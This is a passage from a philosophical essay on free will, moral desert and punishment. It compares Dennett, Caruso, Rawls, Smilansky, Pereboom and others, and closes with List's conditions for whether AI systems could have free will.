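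Dennett rejects retributivism, but he thinks people can still blame someone for what they did in the past. Suppose a friend relies on your promise and you break it without an excuse. She blames you because you promised. Dennett considers this fair because everybody needs to be able to count on other people. Competent adults understand that others will hold them to account and tacitly accept this as a condition of keeping their political freedom. They also have to look after their own competence, so we can blame them for getting drunk or letting somebody dupe them.

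Dennett compares the rules that determine what a wrongdoer deserves to the rules of sport. Football would not survive without penalty kicks and red cards, and a referee can send a player off without finding out whether he created his own character. Dennett challenges sceptics to say whether they would abolish these penalties and, if not, why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to "the much more important game of life".

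One difference is that footballers choose to play. Dennett calls the people who may hold each other responsible the Moral Agents Club. Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, a review of the book, lists babies, bears and people controlled by evil neuroscientists among those the club doesn't punish. Everyone else belongs to it without having chosen to. The assistant never applied and can't resign without leaving human society, so his "tacit" acceptance is not much like consent. The benefits of membership would give Dennett a better argument. The assistant relies on his employer's promise to pay him, and nobody would hire him to work near a till if people didn't trust each other. But an argument from benefits makes the justification depend on how well the arrangement serves him and everyone else in it.

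### The judge and the legislator

On Dennett's view, a court looks only at what the accused did, while good effects justify having courts and penalties at all. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, explained this two-level structure through two questions a boy might ask his father. If the boy asks why a certain man went to jail yesterday, the answer is that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If he asks why people put each other in jail, the answer is that it protects good people from bad ones. Judges look to the past when they deal with particular people, while legislators look to the future when they decide which institutions to have. Rawls thought retributivists were right about the judge's job and utilitarians, who justify things by their benefits to society, were right about the legislator's.

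Suppose thieves are stealing from shop tills across a town and the police can't catch them. A judge could deter the thieves by convicting an innocent shop assistant whom everyone believes guilty. Alexander's rule for when to condemn people might allow this if it prevented enough theft. On the two-level view, the judge may consider only whether she took the money. She didn't, so he must acquit her, however many thefts a conviction would prevent.

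Anyone who wants a different result has to persuade the legislature to let judges convict innocent people, and this power would probably fail by the legislature's own standard. Besides the fear it would cause, Rawls points out that it would spoil people's incentives. Punishment works like a price system, in which stealing costs more than honesty. Roughly,

deterrent = (chance of punishment for thieves − chance of punishment for honest people) × sentence.

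In an invented example, if thieves have a 30% chance of six months in prison and honest people have none, the deterrent is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months. If people learn that judges also convict the innocent, so that an honest person has a 10% chance of the same sentence, the deterrent falls to (0.3 − 0.1) × 6 = 1.2 months.

This doesn't rule out a judge who could convict her and be sure that nobody would find out. Rawls would ask who gave him the authority, since a judge who frames someone has stepped outside his office and a justification of punishment doesn't apply to what he does. But if good effects are the ultimate reason for having the rules, the judge may wonder why he shouldn't break one when that would do more good. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether utilitarian considerations would definitely rule out punishing the innocent. Rawls concludes only that a utilitarian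 justification for an institution that does so is "most unlikely".

### Vargas on building better agents

A legislator also needs to know which effects to aim for. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), the philosopher Manuel Vargas proposes aiming for sensitivity to moral reasons. He separates what people think about responsibility from what they ought to think about it. According to the philosopher Tamler Sommers's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vargas accepts that ordinary thinking about responsibility partly conflicts with determinism. Vargas is a revisionist who wants to change the concept of responsibility to fit what is true and keep using it, unlike Ayer, who claimed to have captured what people meant all along. People revised their idea of water in this way when they learned that it was a compound and not one of four basic substances, but they stopped believing in witches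 altogether.

Sommers complains that in the first half of his book Vargas never shows why we should revise our concept of responsibility, as we did with water, rather than give it up, as we did with witches. He finds the second half, on what praise and blame achieve, much more convincing. A child may at first return a stolen toy only to escape a scolding. After enough scolding and some praise, she may return toys when nobody is looking and notice that taking them upsets people. Vargas thinks this sort of development justifies praise and blame. To judge that the assistant deserves blame, the owner needs to think only that the assistant did wrong and that this calls for blame, without having a theory of why it does.

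Scolding can also teach bad rules. A child who grows up among thieves might learn never to report a theft. To show that blame makes people sensitive to moral reasons, and not merely obedient, Vargas needs evidence that they come to understand those reasons. He accepts that a lot depends on what he calls "moral ecology", the circumstances that help people act morally. If those changed enough, blame could lose its justification, which he says is "not a warrant in perpetuity".

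The philosopher John Doris objects that if desert depends on who would benefit from punishment, hardened criminals who can't improve would seem to deserve the least. Vargas replies that the rules have to work for the whole system, and sparing hardened criminals might weaken deterrence. Some of them may also be responsible for having become hardened.

### McGeer on blame as encouragement

In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) wants to show that people genuinely deserve blame, and she thinks Wallace's appeal to general abilities fails to show this. Suppose the assistant had the ability to respond to moral reasons but didn't use it. If chance kept the ability from operating, just as a fragile glass sometimes survives a fall by chance, it is hard to see why he should be blamed. If he was too lazy to think about the owner, one can ask whether he was able to overcome his laziness, and the same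 problem returns. McGeer concludes that such a person seems to deserve consolation more than condemnation.

McGeer's own proposal is that responding to reasons is a skill people develop and maintain partly through other people's reactions. The assistant needn't have been ready to respond to the right reasons when he opened the till. It is enough that resentment and criticism can make him more sensitive to them. If the owner shouts "You could have done otherwise!", McGeer takes this largely as encouragement. The owner is telling the assistant that he is capable of honesty, and saying so can help to make it true. McGeer also thinks that someone with this skill deserves the criticism he needs to maintain it, because people who withhold that criticism fail to respect him as a person.

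This helps explain why someone might prefer an angry employer to one who quietly moves the cash out of reach. But a student deserves comments on an essay in much the same sense, whether the essay is good or bad, and nobody considers the comments a penalty. McGeer's argument also doesn't support six months in prison unless prison would help the assistant become more honest. A sceptic who accepts forward-looking blame could agree with nearly all of the argument.

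Jefferson, whose theory is close to McGeer's, accepts that someone whom blame could never improve is not morally responsible. She adds that the dead, strictly speaking, no longer deserve blame, though they may have deserved it while alive. Many people who condemn a dead war criminal would find that hard to accept.

### Scanlon on changed relationships

T. M. Scanlon's account in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) doesn't depend on whether blame improves anyone. He imagines learning that his close friend Joe joined in cruel jokes about him at a party and revealed things he had told Joe in confidence. For Scanlon, blaming Joe means judging that his behaviour shows an attitude that damages the friendship, and changing the relationship to match, perhaps by no longer confiding in him or looking forward to seeing him. Scanlon thinks strangers also have a moral relationship, since they can expect some basic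 concern from each other, and wrongdoing can damage that relationship too. The shop owner might stop trusting the assistant and doing him favours.

None of this requires Joe to have created his own character. The attitude is his, whatever caused it, and nobody is obliged to confide in a friend who reveals secrets. The change is a response to what Joe did, so Scanlon comes closer than Dennett or Vargas to a kind of desert that doesn't depend on good effects. But he denies that wrongdoers' suffering is good, and he thinks wrongdoers keep some basic claims on other people, such as help in an emergency.

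Wallace objects that Scanlon leaves out resentment, which many people consider central to blame. Scanlon's account still seems the most convincing of these for everyday relationships, because withdrawing trust needs so little justification. It does little to justify punishment, because prison takes away the assistant's liberty, whereas the owner can withdraw his trust without taking away anything he owed the assistant.

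### From useful to deserved

Critics of Dennett and Vargas object that it may be useful to treat thieves as if they deserved punishment even if they don't deserve it. Similarly, a village's children might be safer if they falsely believed that a deep well was haunted.

Dennett thinks desert is real in the way money is. To him, asking whether people truly deserve anything is as confused as asking whether money has true economic value. A £20 note is worth £20 because people accept it as payment, and a foul deserves a free kick because the rules of football make it so. If our practices create desert in the same way, there is no further fact about desert that they could fail to match.

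This seems right about one kind of desert, but people want desert to justify more than that kind can. Pereboom's foreword to *Just Deserts* describes a man on a remote island who murders everyone else there. He can't reform or leave, and nobody will ever visit. There is no society left for punishment to protect, so anyone who thinks he still deserves punishment is relying on basic desert. Caruso believes many people think this way, and Dennett doubts it. If Caruso is right, Dennett is asking people to give up more than he admits.

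Dennett's kind of desert also can't help anyone choose the rules. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether theft should lead to six months in prison or to unpaid work. It can't justify prison by saying that thieves deserve it, because what they deserve depends on which rule it adopts. People who call for harsher sentences often say that criminals get less than they deserve. On Dennett's account, that can only mean that courts are not following the rules, or that different rules would work better.

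Rawls tried to show that retributivists lose nothing under the two-level view. A criminal law justified by its good effects will forbid only acts that would spread "terror and alarm" if society tolerated them. Rawls argued that retributivists who accept that those acts are wrong must also accept that offenders deserve punishment. But that step needs more argument, since Caruso can agree that theft is wrong and still deny that thieves deserve to suffer for it.

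### Knowing what the practice is for

Pereboom imagines lawyers and judges who consider only what the accused did. They never mention deterrence, which is what justifies the practice. He thinks it would arguably make sense for them to see the penalties as deserved. But real judges can learn what justifies the practice. Suppose a judge believes that protecting people is the only reason to punish, and she has to sentence a thief whom prison won't reform, in a case that nobody will hear about. She may find it hard to tell him sincerely that he deserves the punishment.

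A referee can know that the offside rule exists to make football a better game and still apply it without asking whether a particular decision will improve it. Jefferson defends a similar view of blame. She thinks people may develop morally, and have closer relationships, if they don't aim at improvement every time they blame someone, but she says that whether this works is an empirical question.

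The comparison suits verdicts better than feelings, since a referee doesn't have to resent the striker. If Galen Strawson is right that resentment includes the idea of a very strong kind of responsibility, someone who accepts the two-level view should think their resentment rests on a mistake. But if resentment includes only the thought that the thief showed contempt for the owner, knowing what the practice is for gives them no reason to give it up.

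### Who pays for the practice

Bad luck makes people more likely to break the rules and be punished. Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021) gives the example of an accountant who embezzles hundreds of thousands of dollars and asks for a break because he grew up in poverty. If he can control himself now, he has no excuse under Dennett's rules. Some critics say that punishing people for the good of society treats them merely as a means. A defender can reply that the accountant benefits too, since the same rules protect him from thieves. That reply is fair if the benefits reach everyone, but someone from a poor and violent neighbourhood may get little protection from the law and a good deal of punishment.

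Caruso, like Waller, denies that luck evens out. According to course notes from Gonzaga University, he points to the effects of social class on brain development and to unequal education. Blame may also be biased. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes the philosopher Mich Ciurria's view that people tend to see members of marginalised groups as less rational yet treat them as more blameworthy. If Ciurria is right, the way people actually blame fits poorly with any theory that ties blame to competence, since on such a theory people who seem less rational should be blamed less.

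Dennett answers that human beings are well equipped to overcome bad luck, and that his view exempts people who never became competent. The exemption doesn't cover people who are competent but have had a much harder time than others. Vargas's theory does more for them, because it requires a society to consider the circumstances in which people learn to act morally. If a society gives some people few chances to learn, it has less reason to think that blaming them will serve its purpose. So someone who holds the two-level view can condemn existing rules on the ground that other rules would work better overall, but an unlucky minority could still do badly under the best ones.

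### What Dennett and Caruso agree on

Neither Dennett nor Caruso believes in libertarian free will, and both think American punishment needs serious reform. Dennett calls retributivism "a hopeless muddle" and, according to the Gonzaga University notes, favours shorter sentences, rehabilitation and an end to the death penalty. Caruso accepts that some people have much more self-control than others and that this matters. Like most sceptics, he also accepts forward-looking reasons for restraining offenders. Pereboom calls their positions "substantively quite close" on the basics of free will, and notes that neither wants to justify actual practice by basic desert.

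They still disagree about luck, about manipulation cases like Professor Plum's, and about whether to keep talking of desert, though Dennett thinks part of that last difference is terminological. Dennett insists that a madman the state locks up for public safety is in a very different position from a culprit who deserves punishment. Caruso would replace punishment with something closer to quarantine. He suspects Dennett either agrees with the sceptics already or is bringing retributive punishment back with a new justification. Pereboom finds it unclear whether their disagreement about desert explains why they recommend different treatment for criminals.

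Caruso's best argument uses Dennett's own standard. If practices based on desert are justified only because they work better than the alternatives, a society that could deal with crime better without them should give them up. To defend punishment against Caruso, Dennett would need evidence that it works better than quarantine, and his distinction between causing and controlling can't provide that evidence.

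## The case for keeping the belief, and what life without it would be like

Dennett and Caruso both expect people to live well without believing in libertarian free will. Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, agrees that nobody has it, but he thinks it is mostly good that people believe they do. He calls this view illusionism. If he is right, a deflationary account could be correct and still do harm once the public accepted it. By contrast, Pereboom argues in *Free Will, Love, and Anger* (2009) that people could give up resentment and the belief in basic desert and still keep almost everything they value in each other.

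### Real but shallow distinctions

Smilansky thinks compatibilists draw distinctions that matter. A woman who feels compelled to wash her hands every few minutes becomes freer if therapy cures her, even in a deterministic world. It would be monstrous to punish a one-year-old for waking his parents at night because he wants milk, but it wouldn't be monstrous to punish a 17-year-old for the same thing. Smilansky thinks a decent society has to take such differences in control into account, because treating people according to their choices is a large part of respecting them.

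Smilansky also thinks these distinctions are shallow. He describes a man who spends the best years of his life in prison. The man is sane, planned his crime, and has no excuse that a court or a compatibilist would accept. Yet given his formation and circumstances, he was always going to commit it. His life was "an unfolding of the given". Smilansky concludes that the punishment is just in one way and unjust in another, and that neither judgement cancels the other.

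Lenman (2002), in *On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism*, objects that this deeper injustice makes no sense on Smilansky's own terms. Smilansky considers libertarian free will incoherent, so nobody could possibly have it. Let J be the claim that a punishment is ultimately just, and F the claim that the wrongdoer has libertarian free will. Then:

- Necessarily, if J then F.
- Necessarily, not F.
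- So necessarily, not J.

Ultimate justice is therefore as incoherent as the freedom it requires, and Lenman doubts that anything incoherent can be deep. He would call the prisoner's fate tragic, not unjust. His argument shows that no punishment could have been ultimately just, but the prisoner can still coherently complain that his suffering lacks a justification, even if none was possible.

### What the illusion protects

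Trakakis (2007), in *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, explains that Smilansky thinks most people are under a double illusion. They falsely believe they have libertarian free will, and they don't realise the belief is false. Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, argues that a lot depends on this illusion.

Smilansky worries that people could foresee having an excuse for behaving badly. Suppose a shop assistant is tempted to steal from the till and knows that, whatever he does, he can later say it was never ultimately up to him. That knowledge could weaken his resistance and spare him guilt afterwards. Smilansky thinks we can't sensibly tell people both that behaving well is crucial and that nobody will be to blame if they don't.

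He thinks self-respect is also at risk. In his example, the Devoted Mother brought up her children through decades of poverty, at great sacrifice. If her efforts were only part of a chain of events beyond her control, her pride in overcoming hardship seems to lose much of its point, and so does her children's gratitude. They can be glad of what she did, as a driver is glad of a durable car, but they can't give her deep credit for it.

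Lenman discusses a similar example from Smilansky's book *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), an athlete who has spent years trying to win a medal to prove his superiority. Lenman thinks the athlete could see his talent and drive as luck, rejoice in them, and be less arrogant. Humility may be less comfort to the mother, who never claimed to be superior to anyone. But Lenman adds that effort differs from height even without any illusion, because people can properly hold each other to account for effort. Her children can therefore appreciate her differently from the way people appreciate a car.

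Smilansky's remaining fear is for the innocent. He thinks the idea that people should answer only for what they themselves controlled is arguably humanity's greatest achievement, and notes that the prophet Ezekiel had to insist that sons should not pay for their fathers' sins. If nobody deserves punishment, everybody is innocent in the deepest sense, and convicting someone who did nothing may come to seem less terrible. Smilansky worries less about scapegoats than about courts gradually accepting weaker evidence. In an invented example, a looser standard of proof convicts 200 more burglars a year and 20 more people who committed no burglary. Someone who thinks none of the 220 deserves punishment any more than the others might ask only how many burglaries the looser standard prevents.

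In his book, Smilansky sharpened this worry by imagining one world that punishes only the guilty and another that punishes only the innocent. From the ultimate perspective, he wrote, neither is better. Lenman replies that, since Smilansky also accepts the compatibilist perspective, he should say that the first world is much better overall. A man with a fortune in one bank account and nothing in another still has a fortune. The worry survives as a psychological prediction that people who took up the ultimate perspective would stop caring enough about the difference between punishing the guilty and punishing the innocent.

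The prediction is less worrying for deflation than for scepticism. A public that accepted Ayer's analysis would still believe that the assistant could have left the money alone and had no excuse for taking it. Smilansky calls compatibilism "the best game in town", but he doubts that it can support morality on its own, because people who believe they have only ordinary control may take their achievements and obligations less seriously.

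### Anger and its substitutes

Pereboom calls resentment and indignation "moral anger". He thinks such anger includes the thought that a wrongdoer deserves, in the basic sense, to be its target, so a sceptic should regard it as mistaken. He doesn't expect people to stop reacting angrily when they are hurt, but he thinks they can reduce their anger when they have time to reflect, and that doing so would often improve their relationships.

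Other emotions, such as hurt, shock, sorrow and concern, could take the place of anger. Parents whose son has driven drunk and injured a pedestrian may be too sad to be angry, and telling him so may do more to change him than shouting. *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Pereboom's later work replaces moral anger with a stance of moral protest.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols doubts that sadness can do what anger does. He cites experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which four players could keep their money or put some into a common fund. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them. By the tenth round, contributions had fallen below 20%. Then the experimenters let players pay to reduce each other's money. Contributions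 immediately rose above 60% and reached 90% within a few rounds. Fehr and Gächter think anger drove players to punish. Nichols adds that sadness tends to make people withdraw. Infants who respond to frustration mainly with sadness tend to give up, while angry infants are more likely to keep trying.

Pereboom answers that adults, unlike infants, can combine sadness with a resolve to put things right, as they do when a child falls seriously ill. He also thinks Nichols ignores the harm anger does. Animal trainers have largely moved from punishment to rewards because punishment makes animals fearful and aggressive. Pereboom has no objection to fines for breaking economic rules, which are close to what the players imposed on each other, so the experiments support penalties more clearly than anger. But Nichols can still ask whether players who felt only sad would have spent their own money on penalties,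 since the evidence from animal training doesn't show whether they would.

### One friendship under both accounts

Suppose Carl has promised Nina three times to sit with her sick father while she is at work. Each time he has left the old man alone and gone to the pub.

On Smilansky's account, Nina's resentment fits what happened, since Carl had no excuse and could, in the ordinary sense, have stayed. She could also trace his unreliability to things he never chose, and Smilansky thinks such thoughts should make us somewhat less harsh. But he would not want Nina or Carl to live by them. Guilt might stop Carl from leaving a fourth time, and it will be less effective if he sees his conduct as the result of things he didn't choose.

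On Pereboom's account, Nina feels hurt by what Carl did and worries about what he will do next. She can tell him it was wrong, ask why he did it, and stop relying on him. None of this needs basic desert, because three broken promises are good evidence that he will break a fourth. Carl can feel a kind of guilt too, which Pereboom, following the philosopher Hilary Bok, compares to heartbreak. Heartbreak hurts because of what someone has lost, and nobody thinks of it as a punishment. If Carl apologises and means to change, Nina can forgive him, which for Pereboom means no longer treating what he did as a reason to weaken the friendship.

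So far Nina seems to have lost very little. The accounts differ more if Carl just shrugs. She can protest and end the friendship, but Smilansky says that a consistent sceptic can't blame him. The philosopher George Sher complained that in Pereboom's world wrongdoing is a problem only because of what it means for the future. That seems wrong, since Nina's sorrow and Carl's regret are both about the past. She does have to give up the thought that Carl deserves to feel bad even if it would do no good. Some people would miss that thought, and others would be relieved to lose it.

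Gratitude is harder for Pereboom. Suppose Nina once nursed Carl through a year of illness. Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, point out that we can be thankful to a young child for a kindness without thinking that the child deserves praise, so Carl can be thankful to Nina and show his joy. But if Carl isn't thankful, most people would say that he has denied Nina something she deserved. A sceptic can call his coldness bad and see why it hurts her, but can't say that she deserved his thanks. Smilansky seems right that this is a real loss.

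P. F. Strawson held that mature love between adults would not survive if people weren't morally responsible. *In Defense of Love Internalism* describes how Pereboom and Tamler Sommers reject this. A doctoral thesis, *Responsibility Scepticism and the Reactive Attitudes*, examines whether the sceptics' own arguments threaten love and forgiveness, including their claim that determined actions are relevantly like manipulated ones. Nina would hardly treasure Carl's affection if neuroscientists produced it by pressing a button. A sceptic can answer that his real affection grew out of years of knowing her. That is a good answer, but compatibilists similarly argue that an ordinary history makes Professor Plum responsible. The sceptic then has to explain why history matters for love and not for desert. Perhaps the difference is that punishing someone, unlike loving them, requires a justification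 for hurting them.

### Whether anything is still wrong

Nina also thinks that Carl ought to have stayed with her father. Some philosophers argue that if determinism is true, she can't say even that:

1. If Carl ought to have stayed, he could have stayed.
2. If determinism is true, he could not have done anything except leave.
3. So if determinism is true, it is false that he ought to have stayed.
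4. Leaving was wrong only if he ought to have stayed.
5. So if determinism is true, leaving was not wrong.

Pereboom and Caruso say that sceptics might resist this argument at several points, but that judgements of good and bad would survive even if it succeeded. If a degenerative brain disease makes someone a serial killer, he isn't to blame, but the killings are still morally bad. Nina could still say that it was bad of Carl to leave and would have been better if he had stayed. Pereboom and Caruso think such judgements are arguably enough for moral practice. They seem less adequate in a friendship, though, because a promise that creates no obligation isn't much of a promise. In a later chapter, *Love and Freedom*, Pereboom considers the worry that moral obligations give personal relationships their structure.

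Sceptics have a better reply: the argument doesn't involve desert. To call Carl's leaving wrong is to say that he had decisive moral reasons to stay. Whether he deserves to suffer for it is a separate question. So rejecting basic desert because of luck, as Levy does, is not yet a reason to stop calling actions wrong. The threat comes from determinism, and it depends on what "could" means in the second premise.

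A deflationist can easily deal with that premise. Carl could have stayed, in the ordinary sense that Ayer and Yudkowsky describe. That seems to be all that "ought" requires, since people mostly use the word to guide choices, and telling Carl that he ought to stay may affect whether he does. This sense of "could" needs some tightening, because few people would insist that Luke, the agoraphobic, ought to go out to help a neighbour, but Carl has no such phobia.

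Sceptics might use this ordinary "could" for obligation and demand something stronger for desert. Morris (2023), in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, thinks this is hard to justify. Incompatibilists often tell compatibilists that free will requires an actual ability to do otherwise, and that what someone would have done under other conditions is irrelevant. Demanding that ability for free will but not for obligation looks arbitrary.

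Morris makes a similar complaint about definitions. Sceptics reject Vargas's revised concept of free will because it departs too far from the ordinary meaning. But Morris argues that ordinary people also connect wrongdoing with kinds of punishment that sceptics could never accept, so sceptics who keep the word "wrong" are revising it too. If such revisions are acceptable, Vargas can keep "free will", and if they aren't, sceptics should stop using moral language. Trakakis holds that a determinist can keep responsibility, obligation, rightness and goodness by reconceiving each to some degree. He would then need some other reason to reject Vargas's revision of free will.

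Morris's argument works well against sceptics who rely on ordinary meanings. It is less effective against Pereboom's four cases about Plum, because they don't depend on whether Plum could have done otherwise. There is also a reason to set a higher standard for desert than for obligation. Saying that Carl ought to have stayed makes a demand on him, whereas saying that he deserves to suffer is meant to justify hurting him.

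### Living with a useful falsehood

Many people object to illusionism because it seems to treat the public like children. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* compares it to sanitising school history books so that pupils will keep revering their country. But Smilansky, as Trakakis acknowledges, doesn't think anybody needs to induce the belief, because people already have it. He wants to reform cruel punishments and give moderate compatibilism "another chance", and says we should "at least passively tolerate" illusion where these are not enough. He admits that this is "somewhat demeaning" but thinks the alternative is too risky, because hardly any society has ever done without the idea of responsibility.

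He considers the Calvinists a doubtful exception. Their doctrine of predestination ruled out free will, but they held each other strictly to account, so he thinks they never really absorbed the doctrine. This example seems to count against him, because if whole communities could officially deny free will and remain so strict, deflating the idea of free will in public might be fairly safe.

Paternalists usually deceive people for their own good, but this deception can benefit one person and harm another. The Devoted Mother keeps her pride, while the prisoner serves a sentence that others wrongly think he deserves in the deepest sense. Smilansky says he takes to heart Bruce Waller's charge that he is propping up a belief that supports "a profoundly unjust system". Trakakis suggests that we may deliberately harm someone who doesn't deserve it only if we have very good reason to expect it to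 benefit that person greatly. This is too strict, since it would forbid quarantining someone to protect others from a deadly disease. But the prisoner can still fairly demand a justification that doesn't depend on a falsehood.

Illusionism may also be unstable. Trakakis asks how Smilansky, who knows the belief is false, can keep thinking of himself and others as responsible without deceiving himself. *Choose Your Illusion* asks whether a philosopher who has given up the belief could return to something like innocence. Smilansky answers that we should live mostly inside a "Bubble" of illusion and leave it only when we do philosophy, without fully internalising our conclusions. This is psychologically believable, since most people know they will die but rarely live as if they knew it.

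The Bubble seems less likely to protect a public that has heard the arguments against free will. Smilansky himself says that people now hear from popular books and well-known scientists that there is no free will. If enough people believe this, tolerating the illusion will no longer preserve it. He would then have to defend a belief he thinks false, or help people live by the ordinary distinctions he already accepts. Whether people who lose the belief behave worse is a question for experiments.

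## Whether the disagreement is only about words

Dennett and Caruso both approve of how South Africa dealt with the crimes of apartheid, but they describe it differently. In their interview with Tufts Now, Caruso said the country did better by acknowledging the wrongs and looking forward than it would have by seeking retribution. Dennett replied that South Africa had held the wrongdoers responsible and then pardoned them. If a sceptic and a deflationist want the same treatment for the same people, perhaps they disagree only about what to call it.

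### Banning the term

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, since they already agreed on where the man and the squirrel went.

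David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about what a term means and their whole argument comes from that. He offers a test:

1. Ban the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two people still disagree about, and that was part of their original argument.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement over it isn't verbal too, they were not arguing only about words. If there is none, they probably were.

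Free will is Chalmers's first philosophical example. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist might agree that determinism leaves room for some degree of responsibility, D, but rules out a higher degree, D′, which would justify retribution. If one says that D is enough for free will and the other says that free will requires D′, they disagree only about the meaning of "free will". Their disagreement is about more than words if they differ over whether determinism rules out D′. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson really disagree about responsibility, while Smart and Pereboom may agree about it and differ only over what counts as free will.

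The shop assistant's theft gives us a way to run the test on four people, none of whom may say "free will".

| Claim | Dennett | Caruso | A Strawsonian | A retributivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He could weigh reasons and act on them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is fair to blame him | Yes, under rules that benefit everyone | No, but disappointment is fine | Yes, he showed ill will | Yes, he deserves it |
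| The state may punish him | Yes, laws need penalties | No, but it may protect people from him | Yes, by the standards of the practice | Yes, he deserves it |
| He should suffer even if it does no good | No | No | Perhaps, if indignation calls for it | Yes |

All four accept the first claim. If "free will" just means that ability, Caruso agrees with Dennett that people have it. Dennett sides with Caruso against the retributivist on the last claim, even though Dennett and the retributivist would both say that the thief acted freely and deserves his punishment. Chalmers points out that agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. The agreement between Dennett and the retributivist looks like a good example.

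The remaining dispute between Dennett and Caruso is about blame and punishment, and some of that may be verbal too. When Tufts Now suggested that parents today talk about "consequences" for hitting another child rather than punishment, Dennett called this "misplaced verbal diplomacy". He thinks a child who loses a privilege has been punished, whatever the parents call it. But Caruso also recommends a response that differs in more than name from taking away a toy. He would ask the child why they made that choice, as a teacher might ask an art student, and express disappointment.

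Dennett doubts that Caruso's approach could work without the threat of penalties. He says a quarantine fails if the state can't punish people who refuse to cooperate, and that a law without punishment "is just a suggestion". Caruso could reply that the police can bring someone back to quarantine without punishing him. They might then argue about whether a fine for leaving counts as punishment, which sounds like a dispute about words, but they might also disagree about whether quarantine would work without fines, and that seems to be a question of fact.

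Dennett and Caruso would differ in a similar way over the South African case. If someone had refused to take part in the process, Dennett could say that the state was free to impose the penalty it had been willing to waive. Caruso would first ask whom the penalty would protect.

The disagreement would survive if we also banned the word "deserve". Someone might suspect that the word is the source of the dispute, and the compatibilist Michael McKenna has admitted to having "no clear sense" of what anyone in the debate means by desert. But without it, the retributivist can still say that the theft is a reason to make the assistant suffer, whatever the effects, and Caruso can still deny it. If we banned "reason" too, they might have no way left to state their disagreement. Chalmers allows for this, since people whose language had only one moral word would still disagree about morality even though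 they couldn't restate their disagreements without that word.

### Dennett's concession

Dennett suggested that he and the sceptics might disagree only about words. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he told hard determinists that they might come to think free will, as they understood the term, doesn't exist, but that "something rather like free will does exist" and can support their moral convictions. That view, he wrote, is "perhaps only terminologically different" from his own. Jerry Fodor quoted the passage in *Why would Mother Nature bother*, his review of the book for the London Review of Books, and took it as an inadvertent admission.

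Stephen Morris uses the concession to argue that many compatibilists don't disagree with the sceptics. Some justify penalties only by their good effects, and sceptics can accept that justification. Others say only that people can imagine options, deliberate and act on the result without compulsion, which sceptics don't deny. Morris proposes that everyone should use "free will" for the control that would justify retribution, because that is the control sceptics and libertarians are arguing about. Compatibilists would then have to explain how people whose actions are determined could deserve retribution. Some accept that challenge, and Morris cites John Martin Fischer as a compatibilist who seems to keep a retributive kind of responsibility.

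Pereboom sees the problem that Morris is trying to solve. In his foreword to Dennett and Caruso's book, he notes that few people think Dennett's kind of free will conflicts with determinism, so defining the term Dennett's way leaves compatibilists with almost nobody to argue against. But he also asks whether everyone who rejects basic desert should count as denying free will. People have kept many concepts while changing their accounts of them, often because of science, and enough of the role of "free will" might survive without basic desert to justify keeping the concept.

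Morris seems right about Dennett's defence of penalties, but the point applies only to a sceptic who accepts Dennett's moral outlook. Caruso rejects Dennett's rules about who deserves what, and he wants something other than punishment. He and Dennett can disagree about that even if they agree about how much control the thief had.

Morris's proposal also leaves out resentment. He argues that any kind of responsibility unconnected to reward or punishment is irrelevant to the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists, and he simply assumes that P. F. Strawson was wrong to deny that responsibility needs a metaphysical basis. Yet Pereboom thinks Nina's resentment of Carl, who broke three promises to sit with her father, would rest on a mistake even if she never punished him. A Strawsonian thinks her resentment would be fair, and the two could disagree about this even if they agreed about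 every prison sentence.

### Who is changing the subject

In his review of *Just Deserts*, Maarten Boudry describes a pattern in the debate between Dennett and Caruso. Dennett offers an everyday version of free will or desert, Caruso objects that it isn't the basic kind, and Dennett replies that the basic kind doesn't exist and nobody needs it. Believers in free will and sceptics each accuse the other side of changing the subject.

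Dennett has had much the same argument with the neuroscientist Sam Harris. In *Free Will and Free Will*, Harris says they agree that the libertarian idea of free will makes no sense, that determinism needn't lead to fatalism, and that indeterminism wouldn't make anybody freer. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, still defends a kind of free will that he thinks justifies praise and blame, reward and punishment, and complains that Harris dismisses compatibilism as a form of theology.

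If most people have always understood free will in the libertarian sense, Harris can say that Dennett has given an old name to something else, but Dennett thinks they haven't. A post on Skeptic Ink quotes his view that in real life "could have done otherwise" never means that an exact replay of events would give a different result. On his account, we find out whether a golfer could have holed a putt by watching him try similar putts, and the small differences between them help make the trials informative. Dennett's view is a claim about what people mean, so surveys can help to test it.

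A philosopher can also define free will without mentioning blame. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions: a system has beliefs and goals, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. The second condition is met if we can best explain the system's behaviour by treating it as choosing between alternatives, even if those alternatives aren't open at the level of circuits or neurons. List excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice, but thinks that some more complex AI systems could qualify, as great apes plausibly do. He considers free will necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires more, including the capacity for moral thought. Caruso defines free will as the control needed for basic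 desert, so he could deny that a machine has free will while agreeing with everything List says about how it chooses.

### What people mean by free will

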